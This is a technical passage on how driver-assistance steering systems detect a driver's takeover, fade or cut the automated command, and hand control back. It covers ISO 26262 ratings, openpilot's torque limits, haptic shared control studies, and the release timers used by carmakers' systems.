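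Some research vehicles steer by altering the torque sensor's signal before it reaches the power steering, which then responds as if the driver had pulled the wheel. Takeover detection in these vehicles has to use the original signal, because the altered one includes the policy's own steering command, which looks like a driver's pull.

### What a hazard analysis contributes

Engineers use ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for failures of electronic systems, to decide how much care a function needs. They rate a possible hazard in a particular driving situation on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, the probability of being in that situation, runs from E0 to E4. Controllability, how well the people involved can avoid harm by reacting in time, runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

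A table in the standard converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. Hazards below A need only normal quality management. When all three ratings are at least 1, adding them gives the same result as the table: a total of 7 is A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D.

Becker and colleagues applied this method to a generic lane-centring system. They listed its functions and asked how each could go wrong, using prompts such as "loss of function" and "not requested". For example, one function deactivates the system in response to the driver's input. If this function is lost, the system keeps steering against the driver, and if it activates when not requested, nobody is steering.

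These failures fall under two of the study's five hazards. "Unexpected loss" of the system covers a false takeover that switches off the steering without warning. "Improper transition of control" includes a system that fails to disengage when the driver requests it. Both hazards received level B for designs that keep the driver engaged, and level D for Level 2 cars whose driver may have stopped paying attention.

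Inattention can make such a difference because it reduces controllability. A crash rated S3 in a situation rated E4 gives level B if drivers can easily control the situation (C1), but level D if they mostly cannot (C3). The study cites research in which disengaged drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning sound or vibration. At 30 metres per second, the car covers 21 metres in that time.

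The two errors receive the same level, so the ratings do not favour a high or a low threshold. They do support a cap on the motor's torque. A third hazard, excessive steering that takes the car out of its lane, received level D even with an engaged driver, and for this hazard Becker and colleagues assumed no limit on the system's torque. Their requirements include limiting the system's authority so that it does not interfere significantly with a takeover, and disengaging within a set time after the driver's request. The study leaves the number of seconds to be determined.

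The standard covers only malfunctions, and a threshold that is too high is not a malfunction if the code applies it correctly. Becker and colleagues restrict their study to faulty electronics and leave other dangers to a separate analysis of whether the intended function is safe. The integrity level therefore determines how carefully engineers must build and check the override code, but they have to set the threshold itself from measurements of drivers and roads.

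### Thresholds that change while driving

A single threshold suits some situations better than others, so a designer may let it vary. Suppose a false takeover happens in a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, at 30 metres per second, and the road wheels straighten at once. The car loses the 0.9 m/s² of sideways acceleration that such a bend requires. Its distance from the intended path after *t* seconds is roughly

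*d* = ½ × 0.9 × *t*²

which reaches 1 metre after 1.5 seconds. At half the speed, the same drift takes 3 seconds, and on a straight road the car may hold its lane for longer still.

A false takeover does more harm in bends and at speed, which seems to favor a higher threshold there. But a missed takeover also does more harm at speed, because the car travels farther while the driver steers against the motor. Whether the threshold should rise or fall with speed depends on which harm grows faster, and that differs between cars. A variable threshold also means drivers can't learn one amount of effort that reliably triggers a takeover.

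openpilot's Toyota code keeps the threshold constant and varies a different limit. On angle-controlled models, the policy's command may turn the steering wheel further from centre at up to 15 degrees per second at low speed, but only 7.5 at high speed. This gives the driver more time to react to a bad command without changing the effort needed to override it.

The threshold can also depend on how fast the steering moves. *Methods And Apparatus To Control A Torque Threshold For Hands On/off Detection*, a patent application, compares the speed of the steering rack with a limit and adjusts the torque threshold when the rack passes it. When the rack moves fast in one direction, the claimed method adjusts the threshold for torque in the other. This could allow for the inertia of an unheld steering wheel. The application is about detecting whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, but the same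 correction could prevent false takeovers. Some designs also raise the threshold when a collision is likely, so the system deliberately resists the driver.

### Testing the choice

The UN rules include a track test of the force needed to override the steering system. According to Law Insider's *Overriding force test Sample Clauses*, which reproduces the wording, the car goes through a marked curve at constant speed with the driver's hands off the wheel. The sideways acceleration must be 80 to 90% of the maximum the manufacturer specifies for the system. The driver then steers out of the lane against the system while equipment records the force. The car passes if the force stays below 50 newtons, and the manufacturer must document that this holds across the whole operating range.

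A later amendment, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *01 series of amendments*, requires at least 100 samples a second in dynamic tests. It also lets testers measure the override torque with the car's internal sensor or with an external device such as a steering robot. The internal sensor is convenient, but if it reads low, the test has the same error as the takeover software.

A robot avoids that problem but adds friction of its own. In *Robot friction measurement for LSS*, a procedure from the European car safety programme Euro NCAP, the tester turns the wheel by hand at less than 40 degrees per second and records the torque. If the torque rises and falls once per turn, the robot's ring is off centre and the tester has to realign it.

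The track test checks the driver's effort, which is not quite the same as checking the threshold. In a torque-controlled car with a low cap, the driver can steer out of the lane with much less than 50 newtons even if the software never detects a takeover. Engineers also need to compare when the driver starts to pull with when the software detects it. They should repeat the test with weak pulls, one-handed pulls and pulls in different directions, since a single strong pull would pass under almost any threshold.

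Logged drives are more useful than a track for studying false takeovers, because a track has few of the bumps and resting hands that cause them. Engineers can replay the recorded torque through the detection code at several thresholds and count how often each one triggers. Camera images or a sensor in the steering wheel rim help them judge which of these events were real takeovers. The log needs to contain the torque itself, because openpilot's true-or-false steeringPressed value records the result of only one threshold and can't be used to test others.

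Showing that false takeovers are rare requires a lot of driving. If a car completes *n* hours without a false takeover, and such events occur independently at a constant rate, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. To show a rate below one false takeover per 10,000 hours, they need about 30,000 hours without any.

Logs are less reliable for missed takeovers. Emergency pulls are uncommon, and drivers adapt to their car. Someone who has learned that the steering yields only to a hard pull will pull hard, so the recorded torques can make a high threshold look harmless. A replay also cannot show how differently the driver would have pulled once a lower threshold made the motor yield sooner, so engineers have to test a promising new threshold with people at the wheel.

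## What happens to the policy's command while the driver is steering?

The policy keeps producing steering commands after the car detects the driver's pull. In the motorway example, it may still command torque to the right, towards the middle of the lane, while the driver pulls left to avoid the tyre tread. The car can cut off that command, weaken it as the driver pulls harder, or combine it with the driver's input for as long as both are steering.

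*Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024), from the insurer-funded American road safety institute IIHS, includes a test that shows how these designs differ for the driver. On a straight road, the driver gently steers the car to within 30 centimetres of the lane line, holds it there for at least five seconds and lets go. The tester records whether lane centring switches off completely, pauses but resumes within three seconds of the release, or stays active throughout, perhaps with less force.

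### Cutting the command off

A hard switch passes the policy's whole command while the driver's input is below the takeover threshold and blocks the command once the input exceeds it. Suppose the motor is pushing right with 3 newton metres and the driver pulls left with 5, so the net torque is 2 newton metres to the left. When the car detects the takeover and cuts the motor's torque, the net torque jumps to 5 before the driver can relax. The driver feels the heavy steering wheel suddenly go light, and the road wheels turn further left than intended.

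The driver then has to correct the overshoot, partly by sight. IEEE SMC's *Honest Evaluations of Shared Human-Machine Control Systems* (2016), a set of tutorial slides, puts the delay of visual feedback at more than 200 milliseconds, long enough for a car to travel 6 metres on a motorway. The jolt is worst in an angle-controlled car, where the motor resists the driver hardest. On a straight road in a torque-controlled car, the motor may be applying so little torque that the driver barely notices the switch.

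A hard switch does make it clear who is steering. Once it has acted, the policy contributes nothing.

It works badly for small corrections, though. A driver who veers slightly round a pothole may lose the steering assistance altogether without realizing it. *System and method for providing a variable limit* (Radabaugh, 2019), a patent belonging to the carmaker FCA US, is meant to solve this problem.

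### Fading the command

Radabaugh's patent addresses the problem that a steering system strong enough to hold the car in its lane round a bend makes drivers feel that they are fighting it. The patent limits the system's torque and lowers that limit as driver torque rises, so the motor is strongest when the driver is passive. A driver who pulls on the wheel feels resistance that gives way progressively, and the road wheels respond to the net torque from the driver and the motor.

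In this design the limit never reaches zero, so the system stays on and guides the car back to the middle of the lane after the pothole. It does switch off in an emergency manoeuvre, which it detects when the power of the driver's steering exceeds a set level. A driver leaning on a stationary wheel with 3 newton metres produces no power, while the same torque on a wheel turning at 5 radians per second produces 15 watts.

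A fade can also work when the policy's target is an angle. *Vehicle Steering System*, a patent application with a British priority date of 2016, describes a system that converts a target angle into a motor torque and then limits that torque. The limit falls in proportion to the driver's input.

If the steering controller does not account for the limit imposed by fading, it treats the driver's detour as an error and keeps adding torque to correct it, which engineers call windup. The limit holds back the extra torque until the driver lets go, when the motor can suddenly apply it. To prevent this, the power steering in Radabaugh's design sends the present limit back to the controller. openpilot freezes the part of its correction that accumulates over time whenever steeringPressed is true.

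### openpilot's fade in numbers

openpilot's 2024 code for Hyundai, Kia and Genesis cars calculates the largest torque command it may send in one direction as

upper limit = max(0, min(*M*, *M* + (*A* + *f*·*d*)·*k*))

*M* is the maximum command, *A* the amount of driver torque that the code ignores, *d* the signed driver torque, *f* a scale factor and *k* a multiplier. Taking the minimum keeps the limit from exceeding *M* when the driver pushes in the same direction as the motor. Taking the maximum keeps the limit from falling below zero, where the formula would make the motor help the driver steer away.

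On most of the older models, *M* = 384, *A* = 50, *f* = 1 and *k* = 2, all in the raw units of the car's messages. Torque to the right is positive. If the driver pulls left at 150, then *d* = −150 and the limit is 384 + (50 − 150) × 2 = 184. The limit reaches zero at *d* = −242. The table shows what happens if the policy's steering controller requests 200 units to the right and the driver holds each torque steadily.

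| Driver torque *d* | Upper limit | Command sent |
|---|---|---|
| +150 (with the motor) | 384 | 200 |
| 0 | 384 | 200 |
| −50 | 384 | 200 |
| −100 | 284 | 200 |
| −150 | 184 | 184 |
| −200 | 84 | 84 |
| −242 | 0 | 0 |

The formula caps the command rather than scaling it. In this example, the driver feels no change in the motor until they pull at more than 142, because until then the cap is above the 200 units requested. A mirror-image formula limits leftward commands when the driver pulls right.

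On these cars the fade begins long before the software registers a takeover at 150, and by that point the ceiling has already dropped to 48% of its maximum. A driver who pulls at 160 puts openpilot into its "overriding" state, but the policy may still command up to 164 units from the motor against the driver. On models with the newer CAN FD network, *M* is 270 and *A* is 250, so the fade starts at the takeover threshold of 250 and ends at 385.

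On Nissans, which accept a steering angle command, openpilot also sends a maximum torque. Once the driver is steering, this maximum falls as the driver applies more torque, whichever way they pull, but never below half its normal value. The driver therefore always has some resistance to overcome while openpilot's steering remains active. On torque-controlled Toyotas, openpilot keeps the command within 350 units of the motor's measured torque, so the command can't grow far beyond what the motor is delivering.

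### Limiting how fast the command changes

After calculating the ceiling, openpilot limits how quickly the command can change. On most of the older Hyundai-group models, each update can add up to 3 units of torque or remove up to 7. At 100 updates a second, the command takes at least 1.28 seconds to rise from zero to 384 and at least 0.55 seconds to fall back.

The motor's torque therefore takes time to fade after the driver pulls on the wheel, even when the ceiling drops straight to zero. A command of 200 units takes 0.29 seconds to reach zero, and in that time the car travels almost 9 metres on the motorway. The driver can still steer during the fade, but against a shrinking force.

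Radabaugh explains that the two rates should differ because a fast reduction keeps the driver from having to steer against the policy, while a slow increase avoids startling them. But an instant reduction would cause the same jolt as the hard switch.

The rate limit also makes false alarms less harmful. Suppose a pothole produces a strong leftward reading for five updates while the command is 200 to the right. The command falls by 35 units, to 165, and recovers in another 12 updates. Because a false alarm has such a small effect, a designer can let a fade begin at a low torque, whereas a hard switch needs stronger evidence.

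### Why the limits do not depend on the network

The main computer applies these limits. The panda then repeats the calculation using recent driver-torque readings and blocks any command that breaks the limits. This check uses only the requested torque, the previous torque and the driver's torque, so it works the same way with any policy.

According to the opendbc documentation, the panda's safety firmware also sends nothing to the car until software selects a safety mode.

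comma.ai tries to preserve this arrangement in modified versions of its software, known as forks. Under the rules in *Safety*, a fork that changes the safety code can't use the openpilot trademark, and it must keep the full set of safety tests and pass them. The company bans forks that break the rules, and their users, from its servers. This discourages unsafe changes but cannot physically stop someone from driving with them.

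These limits all apply whether or not the policy's command is correct. If a driver accidentally leans on the wheel in a bend, the fade weakens the policy's command even when that command is right.

### Keeping the motor weaker than the driver

Every fade depends on the torque sensor. Some limits have to hold even if the sensor fails or the software never notices the driver.

The most important limit is the power steering manufacturer's cap on torque requested through messages designed for driver-assistance systems. openpilot steers only through these messages, and comma.ai states that Tesla's FSD uses them too. The panda adds further limits, which comma.ai set after injecting bad commands into test cars.

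*Safety* expresses the overall limit as a time. Following the ISO standards for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, maximum actuation must take 0.9 seconds to move the car 1 metre sideways. If the sideways acceleration were constant, it would be

*a* = 2 × 1 m / (0.9 s)² ≈ 2.5 m/s²

which is nearly three times what the 1,000-metre bend needs at motorway speed.

That leaves an attentive driver a little time to react. Becker and colleagues' study cited about 0.7 seconds for disengaged drivers to begin steering after a warning. By then the car would have drifted 0.6 metres sideways and reached a sideways speed of 1.7 metres per second. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side, so it could cross the line before the driver's correction took effect.

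comma.ai has described what can happen without a suitable cap. Many cars have a parking mode that allows the motor much more torque, because turning the wheels of a nearly stationary car is hard work. The company tested that mode at speed in a Toyota Prius on a closed airstrip, and the tester thought the car was going to flip. It stayed upright, but comma.ai concluded that the mode could throw a car off the road before even an attentive driver could react.

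Detecting the driver's torque would not have made the test safe, because the motor can turn the wheel too far before any override takes effect. comma.ai also doubted that code outside the power steering unit could prevent this, since it would depend on a steering angle sensor that was not designed for safety-critical use. The power steering unit can limit the motor using its own measurements, so the limit should be set there, where a fault in the policy or the main computer cannot remove it.

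### Mixing the driver's input with the policy's

A hard switch and a fade both treat the driver's input as a reason to reduce the policy's. Continuous sharing gives each a weight:

*u* = *α*·*u*driver + (1 − *α*)·*u*policy

Here *u* is the resulting steering angle and *α* is the driver's share of control, from 0 (the policy has full control) to 1 (the driver does). A hard switch is a jump in *α* from 0 to 1. Some designs calculate a similar weight from the driver's average torque over a short period, so that a brief touch has less effect than sustained steering.

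Taken literally, the equation applies only to a car whose road wheels can move independently of the steering wheel, such as a steer-by-wire car. Suppose the driver turns the steering wheel 4 degrees left, the policy's command is equivalent to 1 degree right, and *α* is 0.5. The road wheels move as though the steering wheel were at 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 degrees left. The driver feels the steering wheel reach the intended position but sees the car turn too little.

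The driver would have to turn the wheel to 9 degrees to get the intended 4. If *α* then jumped to 1, the road wheels would suddenly follow all 9 degrees.

Averaging can also turn two good plans into a bad one. If the driver steers left round the tyre tread and the policy steers equally far right, an equally weighted average steers the car straight over it.

Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, criticize an aviation version of this approach, in which a computer sent its own control inputs to the aircraft and the pilot added to them by moving the stick away from the centre. They argue that the pilot can't easily tell what the computer is contributing and so can't tell when to disagree. The aircraft's response to the same stick movement also changes with the computer's input, which could weaken the pilot's sense of how the aircraft handles.

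### Sharing control through the steering wheel

Haptic shared control avoids this by combining forces at the steering wheel. As Abbink and colleagues define it, the human and the automation both apply force to the same control, whose position remains the direct input to the vehicle. The road wheels therefore always follow the steering wheel, and the driver feels the automation's command as a torque.

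The usual design works like a spring attached to the angle that the automation considers best:

*T* = *K*(*x*opt − *x*)

*T* is the guidance torque, *x*opt the best angle, *x* the actual angle and *K* the stiffness. If *K* is 0.2 newton metres per degree, a driver who holds the wheel 20 degrees from the automation's choice must resist 4 newton metres, almost as much as the average two-handed pull in the kick-plate experiment. If *K* is 0.05, the driver must resist only 1 newton metre.

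Abbink and colleagues call this stiffness the level of haptic authority. At zero the driver steers unaided, and when it is too high for the driver to overcome, the car effectively steers itself. A torque-controlled car running openpilot resembles this arrangement, because the motor and driver both apply torque to one shaft until the fade removes the motor's torque. In a haptic design, however, sharing force is the normal way to drive, and the force is tuned so that the driver can interpret it.

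Designers have little theory to guide that tuning. Abbink and colleagues found that developers mostly chose the forces by trial and error. In *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control* (2018), Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues note that published guidelines cover the guidance torques but not the stiffness, which designers usually keep constant. Designers could instead raise the stiffness only as the car approaches the edge of its lane, either in both steering directions or only against steering that would take it over the line.

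A driver can also change the stiffness. Goodrich and colleagues based a flight-simulator design on horse riding. With loose reins, the automation has most of the authority. A firm, sustained input from the pilot tightens the reins and reduces the stiffness. This lets the pilot take over, much as passing a takeover threshold does for a driver, but the automation continues to provide gentle guidance.

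### What the experiments found

The results depend heavily on whether the driver's intended path matches the automation's target path. In an experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie that Abbink and colleagues review, a virtual spring pulled the steering wheel towards a target angle that changed to follow the lane. With this help, drivers followed the lane at least 30% better, and their visual demand, a measure of how much they needed to look at the road, fell by about 29%.

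Griffiths and Gillespie also placed objects in the middle of the automation's path, so that drivers had to steer away from it. The researchers had deliberately made the spring weak enough to allow this, but drivers still worked harder and hit more objects than they did without guidance. The spring kept pulling them back towards the obstacle, as a policy does when it fails to detect a strip of tyre tread.

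A later simulator experiment by Della Penna and colleagues changed the design for this situation. When an object appeared ahead, the system reduced the steering wheel's stiffness around the angle that would hit it. In the most urgent cases the stiffness became negative, so the wheel tended to move away from that angle and the driver needed effort to keep heading for the object. The driver chose left or right, and the guidance then helped them follow that path.

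With this design, drivers had fewer crashes, used less force and steered less than in unaided driving. They also responded at least 100 milliseconds faster, which is 3 metres of travel at motorway speed. Abbink and colleagues attribute the faster response to drivers reacting through their muscles to the change in the wheel. But the automation has to detect the object before it can soften the wheel, so the design can't help in this way when the policy misses the object.

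Lane changes produce a milder conflict, because a system that keeps the car in its lane resists leaving it. Tsoi and colleagues let the automation switch its target to the neighbouring lane, depending on the surroundings and how hard the driver pushed. Drivers felt as if they were pushing the car over a small hill, and using the turn signal reduced the resistance. They kept the benefits of lane guidance and could change lanes with little effort.

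These experiments support the claim that shared control can be smooth and can help drivers who keep their hands on the wheel. They don't show that it handles takeovers better than a fade or a hard switch, since most compared it with unaided driving. Abbink and colleagues acknowledged this and added that researchers often assumed the underlying automation was perfect. They also expected drivers who feel the automation's actions to notice its errors sooner and keep their skills longer, but had no proof of either.

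Drivers also lose this involvement when they supervise with their hands off the wheel, as FSD now permits, because they can't feel the guidance. If they then grab the wheel in an emergency, they meet resistance that they didn't feel build up.

Drivers in most of the experiments sometimes resisted the system, even with both hands on the wheel. Abbink's group built a lane-keeping aid that looked 0.7 seconds ahead, imitated the way people cut corners and stiffened the wheel near the lane edge. It improved lane keeping with less steering activity, but some drivers still pushed against it because they would have taken a different path.

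Shared control makes responsibility harder to settle. If the driver pulls left with 4 newton metres while the motor pushes right with 3, the car may turn too little and clip an obstacle. A Level 2 driver is still responsible for the driving, even though the driver did not choose the path that the two torques produced. An investigator would need a record of both torques to work out whether the driver steered too weakly or the motor resisted too much.

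## When may the policy steer again?

In the motorway example, the driver has steered round the tyre tread, returned to the middle of the lane and relaxed. The policy now steers again by itself if the car uses automatic resumption, but not if it uses latched disengagement. Carmakers disagree about which is safer, and some of their designs don't fit neatly into either category.

### What four current systems do

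Tesla's FSD latches, meaning that once the driver disengages it, it stays off until the driver restarts it. According to the American owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, drivers can disengage it by pressing the brake, pressing the right scroll button on the steering wheel or steering manually. They restart it by pressing the scroll button again or, if the relevant setting is on, a touchscreen button. Tesla's manual for the Netherlands describes the steering option as applying "turning force to the steering wheel", but neither manual states how much force is needed.

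Tesla has since added an exception. Electrek reported in September 2026 that a feature running in the background during manual driving can steer to avoid a collision. It may also engage if the car detects that the driver has "accidentally disengaged FSD". The car then has to determine whether the driver meant to take over, which takeover detection can get wrong.

GM's Super Cruise, which steers using a detailed map as well as cameras, can resume steering by itself. While the driver steers, a light bar on the steering wheel pulses blue. GM TechLink's *Updated Super Cruise Driver Escalation and Lane Change Features* tells drivers to keep the car centred in its lane until the bar turns green. In tests described in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), the system resumed only after the driver had returned to the middle of the lane and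 stopped steering, sometimes after a further delay.

GM's wording could cause mode confusion. Buick, a GM brand, says a pulsing blue bar means that Super Cruise "is active" but has detected manual steering. A driver could take "active" to mean that the car is still helping to steer.

Ford's BlueCruise stays on when the driver makes a small steering correction, so there is no real handback afterwards. In the company presentation *BlueCruise*, Cunningham (2024) distinguishes overriding the system with steering torque from cancelling it with the brake. Ford's *Designed for Trust* (2026) says that a driver can move over within the lane to avoid a pothole without deactivating the system. IIHS found that the lane centring kept working throughout a similar manoeuvre.

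openpilot falls between GM's and Ford's designs. It may still send a reduced torque command during an override, which ends when the steeringPressed flag clears. In the 2024 code for Hyundai, Kia and Genesis cars, that happens about 50 milliseconds after the driver lets go. The driver doesn't have to centre the car first.

### The case for each design

The main argument for latching is that it prevents one kind of mode confusion. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driver who thinks the system is off when it suddenly adjusts the steering. In a latched design, the policy steers only if the driver has asked it to since the last override. This also prevents a timer that is too short from letting the policy resume steering in the middle of a swerve.

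But latching is dangerous for a driver who lets go expecting the policy to resume, and it makes small corrections tedious. Alexandra Mueller of IIHS suggests that drivers may be less willing to intervene because "it's a pain to reactivate the system again and again". IIHS therefore recommends in its rating rules that lane centring share the steering with the driver instead of switching off. NHTSA raised a similar concern when it compared Tesla with other carmakers.

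Mueller and colleagues showed 1,260 American owners of Tesla, GM, Ford and Nissan or Infiniti cars a video of a driver steering gently from one side of the lane to the other, then asked how their own car would respond. The Tesla owners answered about Autopilot, which is older than FSD and also latched. Most owners of every make thought the system would stay on, and a small minority thought it would switch off completely.

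The Tesla owners' answers weaken the case for latching, because a latch prevents confusion only if drivers know it has switched the system off. But the owners answered from memory, and in the car, the display and warning sounds might have corrected some of them.

The researchers then showed a pickup truck towing a trailer and weaving in the next lane. Ford and Nissan owners, whose systems stay on when the driver steers, were 48% less likely than Tesla and GM owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel (95% confidence interval 22% to 67%). They were also 29% more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane (12% to 46%).

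The first of these differences is small in absolute terms. The share who would keep their hands off was 9% for Tesla, 11% for GM, 7% for Ford and 3% for Nissan. The figures are also stated intentions, and buyers of different makes of car may differ in other ways.

The survey provides even less evidence on latching versus automatic resumption. GM's system resumes by itself, but only 33% of its owners said they would steer to one side, the same share as Tesla owners, compared with 44% of Ford owners and 41% of Nissan owners. If the design caused the difference, the benefit may come from continuous help rather than help that stops and then returns. Mueller and colleagues also note that some systems that stay on resist so strongly that drivers complain of fighting them, but their survey could not measure this effect.

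A car can combine the two approaches, as in Radabaugh's patent, by keeping automated steering on through small corrections and switching it off after a violent one. This works better than a single rule would, because a driver who has just swerved hard around a tyre tread may want to keep steering for a while, but one who has moved over slightly for a lorry probably doesn't want to press a button each time to turn automated steering back on.

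### Tracing a latch through research code

Dataspeed, an American company, makes drive-by-wire equipment, which lets a researcher's computer operate a car's steering, pedals and gears. Its published code from 2019, Dataspeed's *DbwNode.cpp*, passes commands to the car and contains a simple latch:

1. The steering module reports an override by setting a flag in its regular message to the computer.
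2. If the system is enabled, the code responds by setting a variable named enable_ to false.
3. The code announces to the other programs that the system is off and logs a driver override on the steering wheel.
4. If the driving software keeps sending steering commands, the code forwards messages with the steering request left blank.
5. When the driver lets go and the flag clears, enable_ stays false.

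The same variable governs the brakes, accelerator and gears, so a pull on the wheel also ends the computer's control of speed. The computer therefore can't keep holding the car's speed after it has stopped steering.

To restart the system, someone has to press certain pairs of cruise-control buttons together, or a program has to send an "enable" message. The system won't start if the code has recorded a fault in the brakes, throttle, steering, steering calibration or watchdog. If the steering module still reports an override, the code sends it a request to clear the override flag 20 times a second, and the system starts once the flag clears.

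A program can send the enable message, so whether the latch prevents automatic resumption depends on the rest of the researchers' software. If a program sent the message after every override, the policy would resume steering automatically, with no change to Dataspeed's code.

### Four timers that are easy to confuse

| Timer | What starts it | What happens when it ends | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|
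| Release timeout | Driver input falls below the release threshold | The policy may steer again | About 50 ms in openpilot's 2024 code for Hyundai-group cars |
| Re-engagement delay | An event ends, such as a turn signal | The policy may steer again | 0 by default in sunnypilot |
| Torque ramp | The policy resumes steering | The command can reach full strength | At least 1.28 s on most older Hyundai-group cars with openpilot |
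| Watchdog | The last valid command arrives | The car stops obeying the computer | 100 ms in Dataspeed's system |

The release timeout depends on the driver's input. If torque rises again before the time is up, the timer goes back to zero.

A re-engagement delay starts after an event other than the driver letting go of the wheel. For example, sunnypilot, a modified version of openpilot, can optionally pause steering while the turn signal is on. A second setting delays the return of steering after the signal ends, so that the driver can finish the manoeuvre. This delay is zero by default, so a driver who cancels the signal halfway through a lane change may find the policy steering again before the car has settled in the new lane. The delay also doesn't detect whether the driver has let go, so a car needs the release timeout as well.

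The torque ramp begins only after the policy has permission to steer, so the ramp time adds to the release timeout. With a timeout of 0.5 seconds and a ramp of 1.28 seconds, the motor can't reach full torque until 1.78 seconds after the driver lets go. Gentle steering returns sooner, since a command of 100 units takes 0.34 seconds to build up at openpilot's rate of 3 units per update.

Designers may also limit the ramp for reasons unrelated to handback. MoreTorque's *Torque Interceptor 2*, the documentation for an add-on steering device, says the device's rate limit should ensure that a car on a straight road takes at least 1.7 seconds to leave a 3.7-metre lane. The limit protects the driver against wrong commands, and it also makes correct commands return gradually.

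The watchdog is meant to stop the steering from continuing to follow an old command if the computer crashes or loses its connection in a bend. It is unrelated to the driver letting go. Dataspeed's steering module switches itself off after 100 milliseconds without a command, during which a car on the motorway travels 3 metres.

A frozen program might keep sending its last command on time, so Dataspeed's watchdog also checks a counter in the messages and reports a fault if the counter stops increasing. It can then alert the driver and apply the brakes. Unlike the other three timers, which control how steering returns to the policy, the watchdog takes steering away from the policy when it expires.

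### Why release needs its own threshold and a timer

With hysteresis, the level at which a system switches depends on its current state. Dataspeed's code uses it for the brake lights on cars with older firmware. The lights come on when the brake command rises above 22% of its range and go off when it falls below 20%. With a single threshold, a command hovering around that level would make the lights flicker.

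Driver torque fluctuates much more than a computed brake command, so it needs a wider gap between the takeover and release thresholds. The following invented trace shows a driver who pulls left round the tyre tread and then steers right to straighten the car. Positive torque is to the left. The takeover threshold is 2 newton metres in either direction. The first method releases below the same threshold, while the other two release below 1 newton metre. The last method also has a release timeout of 0.6 seconds.

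| Time (s) | Torque (N m) | One threshold | Two thresholds | Two thresholds and timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.3 | Policy | Policy | Policy |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | **Driver** | **Driver** | **Driver** |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | Policy | **Driver** | **Driver** |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | **Driver** | **Driver** | **Driver** |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | Policy | **Driver** | **Driver** |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | Policy | Policy | **Driver** |
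| 1.2 | −0.6 | Policy | Policy | **Driver** |
| 1.4 | −1.7 | Policy | Policy | **Driver** |
| 1.6 | −2.3 | **Driver** | **Driver** | **Driver** |
| 1.8 | −1.9 | Policy | **Driver** | **Driver** |
| 2.0 | −0.8 | Policy | Policy | **Driver** |
| 2.2 | −0.3 | Policy | Policy | **Driver** |
| 2.4 | 0.1 | Policy | Policy | **Driver** |
| 2.6 | 0.0 | Policy | Policy | Policy |

With one threshold, control switches between the driver and the policy six times in less than two seconds. In a car with a hard switch, the driver would feel the wheel go light and heavy again each time.

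The second threshold removes the rapid switching but still gives the policy control at 1.0 seconds, while the driver is still manoeuvring. The 0.6-second timeout prevents this. The torque is low at 1.0 and 1.2 seconds, but it rises above 1 newton metre again before the timer runs out, so the timer restarts. The policy resumes only at 2.6 seconds, after the driver has finished.

openpilot's Hyundai code uses one torque threshold both to set and to clear its flag, but rapid switching does less harm there because the motor's torque fades gradually.

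### Choosing the release timeout

A short timeout can fail in any swerve, because the driver's torque passes through zero when the steering changes from left to right. At about that moment, the road wheels point straight ahead but the car is at its greatest angle to the lane. Low torque can therefore mean either that the driver has finished steering or that the car is halfway through a swerve.

If the torque follows a sine wave with a peak of *A* and a period of *P*, the time it spends below a release threshold *r* as it crosses zero is

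*t* = (*P*/π) × arcsin(*r*/*A*)

with the arcsine in radians. For a quick swerve with a peak of 3 newton metres, a period of 3 seconds and a release threshold of 1 newton metre, *t* is 0.32 seconds. For a gentler manoeuvre with a peak of 2.2 newton metres and a period of 6 seconds, it is 0.90 seconds. Any shorter timeout would give control back too early, so a value that suits an emergency can be too short for an unhurried change of lane.

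The consequences could be serious at the tyre tread. If the sideways acceleration in the quick swerve peaks at 1.5 m/s², the car is moving left at about 1.4 m/s when the torque reaches zero. If the policy has not detected the tread, it may steer back towards the middle of the lane, where the tread is.

A long timeout fails when the driver really has let go. At 30 metres per second, a car pointing 1 degree away from the direction of the lane drifts sideways at

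30 × sin(1°) ≈ 0.52 m/s

and a 2-second timeout costs about 1 metre. A car 1.8 metres wide, starting in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, would cross the line after 1.6 seconds. In a 1,000-metre bend, it could drift about 1.8 metres in the same 2 seconds.

In this example, a timeout of about 1 second narrowly avoids both errors on a straight road. With a slower manoeuvre or a larger heading error, no timeout would avoid both. It would help to add a sensor in the steering wheel rim, which could detect that the driver is still holding on during the zero crossing, and to use the cameras, which could detect that the car is still at an angle to its lane.

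Very little published evidence supports any particular release timeout. The manuals for FSD, Super Cruise and BlueCruise don't give one, and IIHS mentions Super Cruise's lag without saying how long it lasts. IIHS's rating test uses a three-second limit to classify designs, which doesn't show that a three-second gap is safe. openpilot's 50-millisecond delay is a by-product of its filter against false overrides. No published experiment seems to have varied the release timeout in one car and measured both how often the policy returned too early and how far the car drifted when it returned late. Until someone runs that experiment, designers have to rely on calculations like these and on their own unpublished tests.

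### Returning without a jolt

Even a well-timed handback can be rough if the controller starts from an old command. Suppose the steering wheel is 6 degrees left of centre when the driver lets go, but the last command to an angle-controlled car was 1 degree right. Dataspeed's code assumes a wheelbase of 2.85 metres and a steering ratio of 14.8 (the steering wheel turns 14.8 degrees for each degree at the road wheels). With those values, an immediate 7-degree change at 30 metres per second would alter the car's sideways acceleration by about 2.6 m/s², ignoring tyre slip, which is slightly more than openpilot's limit for maximum actuation.

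At handback, the controller should start from the wheel's current angle and move gradually towards the policy's target. In a torque-controlled car, it can start from the torque the motor is applying. It helps that the policy plans a new path from the latest camera images, but this doesn't clear old errors from the steering controller.

Those errors build up in the integrator, the part of the controller that adds up past errors to correct a lasting one, such as the effect of a steady side wind. An override can therefore cause windup. Suppose the car's sideways acceleration differs from the policy's target by 1 m/s² for 3 seconds. With an integral gain of 0.15, a value listed in sunnypilot's documentation, the integrator accumulates

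0.15 × 1 × 3 = 0.45 m/s²

of unwanted correction. If nothing removed it at handback, it would push the car about 0.2 metres sideways in the first second.
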